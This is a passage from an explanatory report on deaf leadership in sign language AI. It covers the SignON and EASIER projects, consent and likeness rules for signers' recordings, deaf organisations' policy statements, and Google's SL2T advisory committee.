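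There are also too few deaf researchers to join every project. The audit's search alone found 222 papers from less than three years. Deaf researchers who accept every invitation have no time for their own research, and those who decline may feel they are letting their community down. The audit team therefore ask hearing researchers to hand over the agenda and the public role to deaf colleagues, and to take on supporting work such as organising access and promoting deaf researchers' training. They also want all researchers to state their background in their papers.

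The team admit that institutions can turn deaf leadership into tokenism by appointing a deaf person to a project without changing its aims. They also acknowledge that attention may go to deaf people who already have the most power, and the five team members describe themselves as privileged in education and literacy. Being deaf does not prevent mistakes either, as two of the team helped to create ASL Citizen, a dataset the audit also criticises.

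The shortage shows in the literature on this question. Maartje De Meulder co-wrote the audit and the main study of European co-creation projects, and contributed to the European Union of the Deaf's publication on AI. Abraham Glasser worked on the paper about ASL signers and machine learning practitioners, on an American coalition's guidance, and in the World Federation of the Deaf's expert group on AI. Because these documents share contributors, their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus among deaf people than their number suggests.

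No study appears to have compared the systems that deaf-led and hearing-led teams produce. The case for deaf leadership rests partly on errors that signers would have noticed, such as giving two different signs the same label, and partly on the principle that the people who bear the consequences should make the decisions. That principle would still hold if a hearing-led team built the more accurate model.

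### Two European projects

In 2018 the European Union announced funding for translation apps covering signed and spoken languages, on condition that developers worked with users. The European Union of the Deaf (EUD) took part in 13 bids because it expected the projects to go ahead with or without it. Two won funding, EASIER (4 million euros) and SignON (5.6 million euros), and ran from 2021 to 2023. Each had more than 60 members, and neither had a deaf academic as principal investigator.

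*Lessons in co-creation* (De Meulder, Van Landuyt and Omardeen, 2024) describes what deaf people changed in two projects, SignON and EASIER. SignON had planned to support conversations between deaf clients and service providers, and considered emergency news broadcasts. After deaf users rejected some of these uses, it limited the app to low-risk situations and chose hospitality for its main demonstration. EASIER tested prototypes with users twice and used the results to improve the avatar's mouthing and the app's layout. Deaf participants had more influence on SignON's aims than on EASIER's, because restricting where an app is used is a bigger decision than adjusting an avatar's mouthing.

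SignON gave deaf people less influence on the technology. Its many community events didn't include regular demonstrations of prototypes, so the developers got little or no feedback from deaf users as the work progressed. Some partners in the two projects were reluctant to show unfinished work because deaf audiences had reacted badly to earlier projects. De Meulder and colleagues think low ratings can be useful, because funders can learn from them that a technology isn't ready.

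Deaf partners in the SignON and EASIER projects did work that nobody had budgeted for. They arranged interpreters when others forgot, taught hearing colleagues how to present information to deaf audiences, and used their own contacts to find participants. Some felt pressure to sign for data collection because so few project members were deaf. Both projects had deaf experts on their advisory boards, four of six members in SignON and two of four in EASIER, but did not pay them.

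The choice of facilitator affected whose views the projects collected. The EUD, a predominantly white organisation, asked another organisation, Saved By The Sign, to lead discussions with deaf people from ethnic minorities. In one round of evaluations for EASIER or SignON, the only group known to include non-binary participants was the one with a non-binary facilitator. Some deafblind and older people preferred individual interviews to group discussions.

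Van Landuyt and Omardeen worked on both projects for the EUD, and their study relies on informal observations they hadn't planned to collect. It is an insider account with no comparison project, but EUD staff could see unpaid work that official reports would probably leave out.

*Generating Signed Language Instructions in Large-Scale Dialogue Systems* (2024) describes a smaller collaboration, in which signers at Gallaudet University advised on an assistant that gives instructions in ASL. Others had already decided to build the product, and the signers' feedback improved its interface by changing the size of the text, images and video, and which information was written and which was signed.

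### Pairing signers with machine learning experts

The study that began with Kamikubo's surveys also brought deaf people and AI developers together before a project had started. In each of eight sessions, an ASL expert and a machine learning expert wrote down questions a team should ask, without trying to answer them. The researchers published the resulting 150 questions, grouped into ten themes, for other teams to use.

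The ASL experts asked more about why a project should exist, whom it affects and what could go wrong, while the machine learning experts asked more about objectives, scope and deliverables. On data collection, the ASL experts asked "Who should we recruit?" and the machine learning experts asked "What are our resources?" A project that starts from its resources is likely to choose television interpreters, because their recordings already exist. One participant warned that AI's potential to flatten linguistic diversity "could be a form of genocide".

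The surveys suggest why these conversations are difficult. Of the practitioners, 74 per cent wrongly thought ASL was universal. The signers named communication access as their biggest barrier to working with hearing people, because interpreters were scarce and varied in quality, and typed messages lost nuance. *Conducting HCI Research with the Deaf Community in American Sign Language* (Mahajan, Boll and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team that includes deaf signers and hearing people who don't sign works together.

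The study's main product is its list of 150 questions, and it is too early to say whether using them changes what teams build. A developer could test this by giving the list to some new project teams and not others, then comparing the datasets they choose.

### Terms for recordings

A sign language recording shows the signer's face and body, and often their home. The Boston University Deaf Center points out that researchers can't remove a signer's identity from a recording the way they can delete a name from a form. A11y Paradise's *Sign Language and Technology* summarises research in which videos that hid the signer's torso gave the strongest anonymity, and 88 per cent of participants agreed that they disguised the person. But viewers missed the body language, and one said it "doesn't feel like real signing". Pose landmarks, which SL2T uses, remove the picture but keep the way the person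 moves.

Anonymity is hard to protect even in written reports, because many deaf people know one another. The EASIER project kept its report on early focus groups confidential, since quotations might have identified participants. This protected them, but other researchers couldn't learn from their answers and might ask the same communities again.

Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues list the conditions that deaf organisations and researchers want. The first is consent in a sign language, because a contributor who reads English as a second language may not fully understand a written consent form. SignON's events offered both written and signed consent forms.

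Reuse needs separate limits. The ethical framework in Venade's publication for the EUD requires new consent for any use beyond the original purpose. Suppose a signer records 500 signs for an online dictionary, and a company later wants the clips to train an avatar that sells insurance. Under the EUD's rule, the company would need the signer's consent for the new use. That is difficult to get if the dictionary's creators have released the clips publicly and no longer have the signer's address. None of the framework's 14 points covers models already trained on the recordings, and withdrawing a video doesn't change those models.

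The EUD also treats a person's face, expressions and signing style as part of their professional and cultural identity, and says developers may not clone them without "explicit, prior, and separate written authorisation". This rule is clear for an avatar that copies one presenter, but less clear for a model that learns from the BBC's interpreters and blends their signing, since all of them have contributed but none is recognisable. Interpreters who agreed to interpret a television programme did not thereby agree to let their movements be used to build a system that could replace them.

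The EUD asks that pay reflect how long, how widely and for what purpose a developer uses the data. A flat hourly fee doesn't meet that standard if the recording later supports a commercial product. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues also call for contributors to share in the benefits, so that they are not unpaid "raw material". Pay is uneven even in projects designed around users. EASIER paid the people who evaluated its prototypes, but its first focus groups consisted of volunteers, and SignON didn't pay the audiences at its events.

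Scraped video meets almost none of these conditions. A11y Paradise cites Bragg and colleagues, who noted that some ASL datasets were taken from the internet without the signers' consent, a practice that deaf people see as extractive. YouTube-ASL was published only as a list of videos, so new users of the dataset can't get a clip once its owner deletes it. That gives signers some control, but only if they know their video is on the list.

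Strict consent rules can make a dataset less diverse. Web collections include thousands of signers, far more than ASL Citizen, whose contributors chose to take part. A project that follows every rule will probably have fewer signers unless it spends much more on recruitment, and the smaller sample may leave out the regional and ethnic varieties that the rules are meant to protect. More funding can solve much of this problem. Large companies can afford to pay thousands of signers, so they have a weaker excuse for scraping than a university team does.

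### What deaf organisations ask for

The World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters published a joint statement on signing avatars in 2018. They accepted avatars for pre-recorded information that doesn't change, as in hotels and railway stations, but opposed them for information that is live, complex or important to deaf people's lives. The statement predates phone tools that translate from signing, so it covers only translation into signing.

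The EUD's 2025 framework covers AI that translates both to and from sign language. It says that AI must complement interpreters, whose role in legal, medical, educational and democratic settings it calls "indispensable". Its rules on data cover consent, likeness and pay. Frankie Picron, the EUD's executive director, writes in the preface that the European Union's AI Act does little to protect the linguistic and cultural rights of deaf people.

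In the United States, the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology, or Co-SET (2024), aims to develop standards that give sign language users functionally equivalent technology. It grew out of an advisory group that included the heads of the national registry of interpreters and of an organisation for deaf people's access to technology, as well as the head of technology at a sign language AI company. In its slides *Advocating for #DeafSafeAI Regulations* (2024), the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting states that "Deaf people need to be decision makers at every step" and presents its proposals as "A Legal Foundation for Ubiquitous Automatic Interpreting".

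This suggests a difference from the EUD. A standard for automatic interpreting implies that software could one day meet it, whereas the EUD's wording protects human interpreters in critical settings however good the software becomes. The choice between these positions matters more as translation improves, because objections based only on errors become weaker.

Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues find a shared demand for deaf people to hold real decision-making roles throughout the policy documents on AI and sign language, including those from the World Federation and Co-SET and a 2025 document from the British Deaf Association. Many details remain open. For example, the EUD wants data collection to involve native signers, while Desai and colleagues object to treating native signers as the standard.

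Some of the groups that helped write or fund these positions have a financial interest in them. Interpreters could lose work to AI, and their associations co-wrote the World Federation's statement and helped to lead Co-SET's predecessor. Signly, a vendor, sponsored the EUD's publication. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and interpreters and vendors know the practical problems well, but their views are no substitute for those of deaf users.

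American organisers are trying to widen the discussion. The Boston University Deaf Center hosted the first SLxAI Summit in April 2026, with 220 people from more than 50 organisations. Gallaudet University reports that the group behind the summit plans to adopt bylaws, promote standards and train deaf people in AI, which could eventually ease the shortage of deaf researchers.

### Google's advisory committee

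When Google DeepMind released SL2T in August 2026, it announced an AI Sign Language Advisory Committee of "many global Deaf organizations and subject-matter experts". It calls the arrangement participatory governance and says that the committee directly influences its priorities. The announcement doesn't name the members or explain who chose them or whether Google pays them.

Google plans to write an impact report with the committee for every major sign language release, as it did for the first. Shared authorship is better than private consultation because members can refuse to sign a report that hides a serious fault. They can also resign publicly, which would harm a company that presents the product as built with deaf people.

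The announcement doesn't mention the committee having the power to delay or stop a release. Without that power, its influence depends on Google's willingness to listen. Google could strengthen the committee by publishing its membership, letting members record disagreements in the impact report, and agreeing in advance on tests that a new version must pass. The tests would matter most as Google adds languages, because a committee that knows ASL well can't judge a release in another sign language without members who use it.

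The low-stakes limit that Glenn reported is harder still to enforce, because people can use the same keyboard to message a friend or a doctor. Google could show a warning when a translation mentions medicine or the police, but this would fail when the translation is wrong. The purchasing rules that Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues recommend work when a hospital buys a translation system, but not when a receptionist asks a deaf patient to use the free feature on their own phone.

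Laws and regulators have power over hospitals that an advisory committee lacks. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act already requires hospitals to communicate effectively with deaf patients, so a patient can complain if staff rely on an app that fails. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues also want users to have a way to report harm and seek redress from those who deploy the tools.

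The history of video remote interpreting is one reason to settle such rules early. At an event transcribed in 3Play Media's *Advocating for DeafSafeAI Regulations ACCESS 2024* (2024), Star Grieser, who heads the American registry of interpreters, said companies had introduced it 20 to 25 years earlier without deaf people's input, even for high-risk situations. Google did better with SL2T, consulting deaf experts before its release and limiting its intended use.

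Caution also has drawbacks, and deaf people are among those who want the technology in use. Sam Sepah, a deaf Google employee, conceived the SL2T project. In Kamikubo's survey, 30 per cent of the ASL signers thought that software could already recognise single signs or would do so within two years, while the machine learning practitioners estimated three to ten years. About two years after the survey was published, Google released a phone feature that translates whole ASL sentences, so the optimistic signers were more accurate. Someone who can sign a web search today gains nothing from waiting for a model that is reliable enough for a courtroom, provided that nobody uses the search feature as a reason not to book an interpreter.
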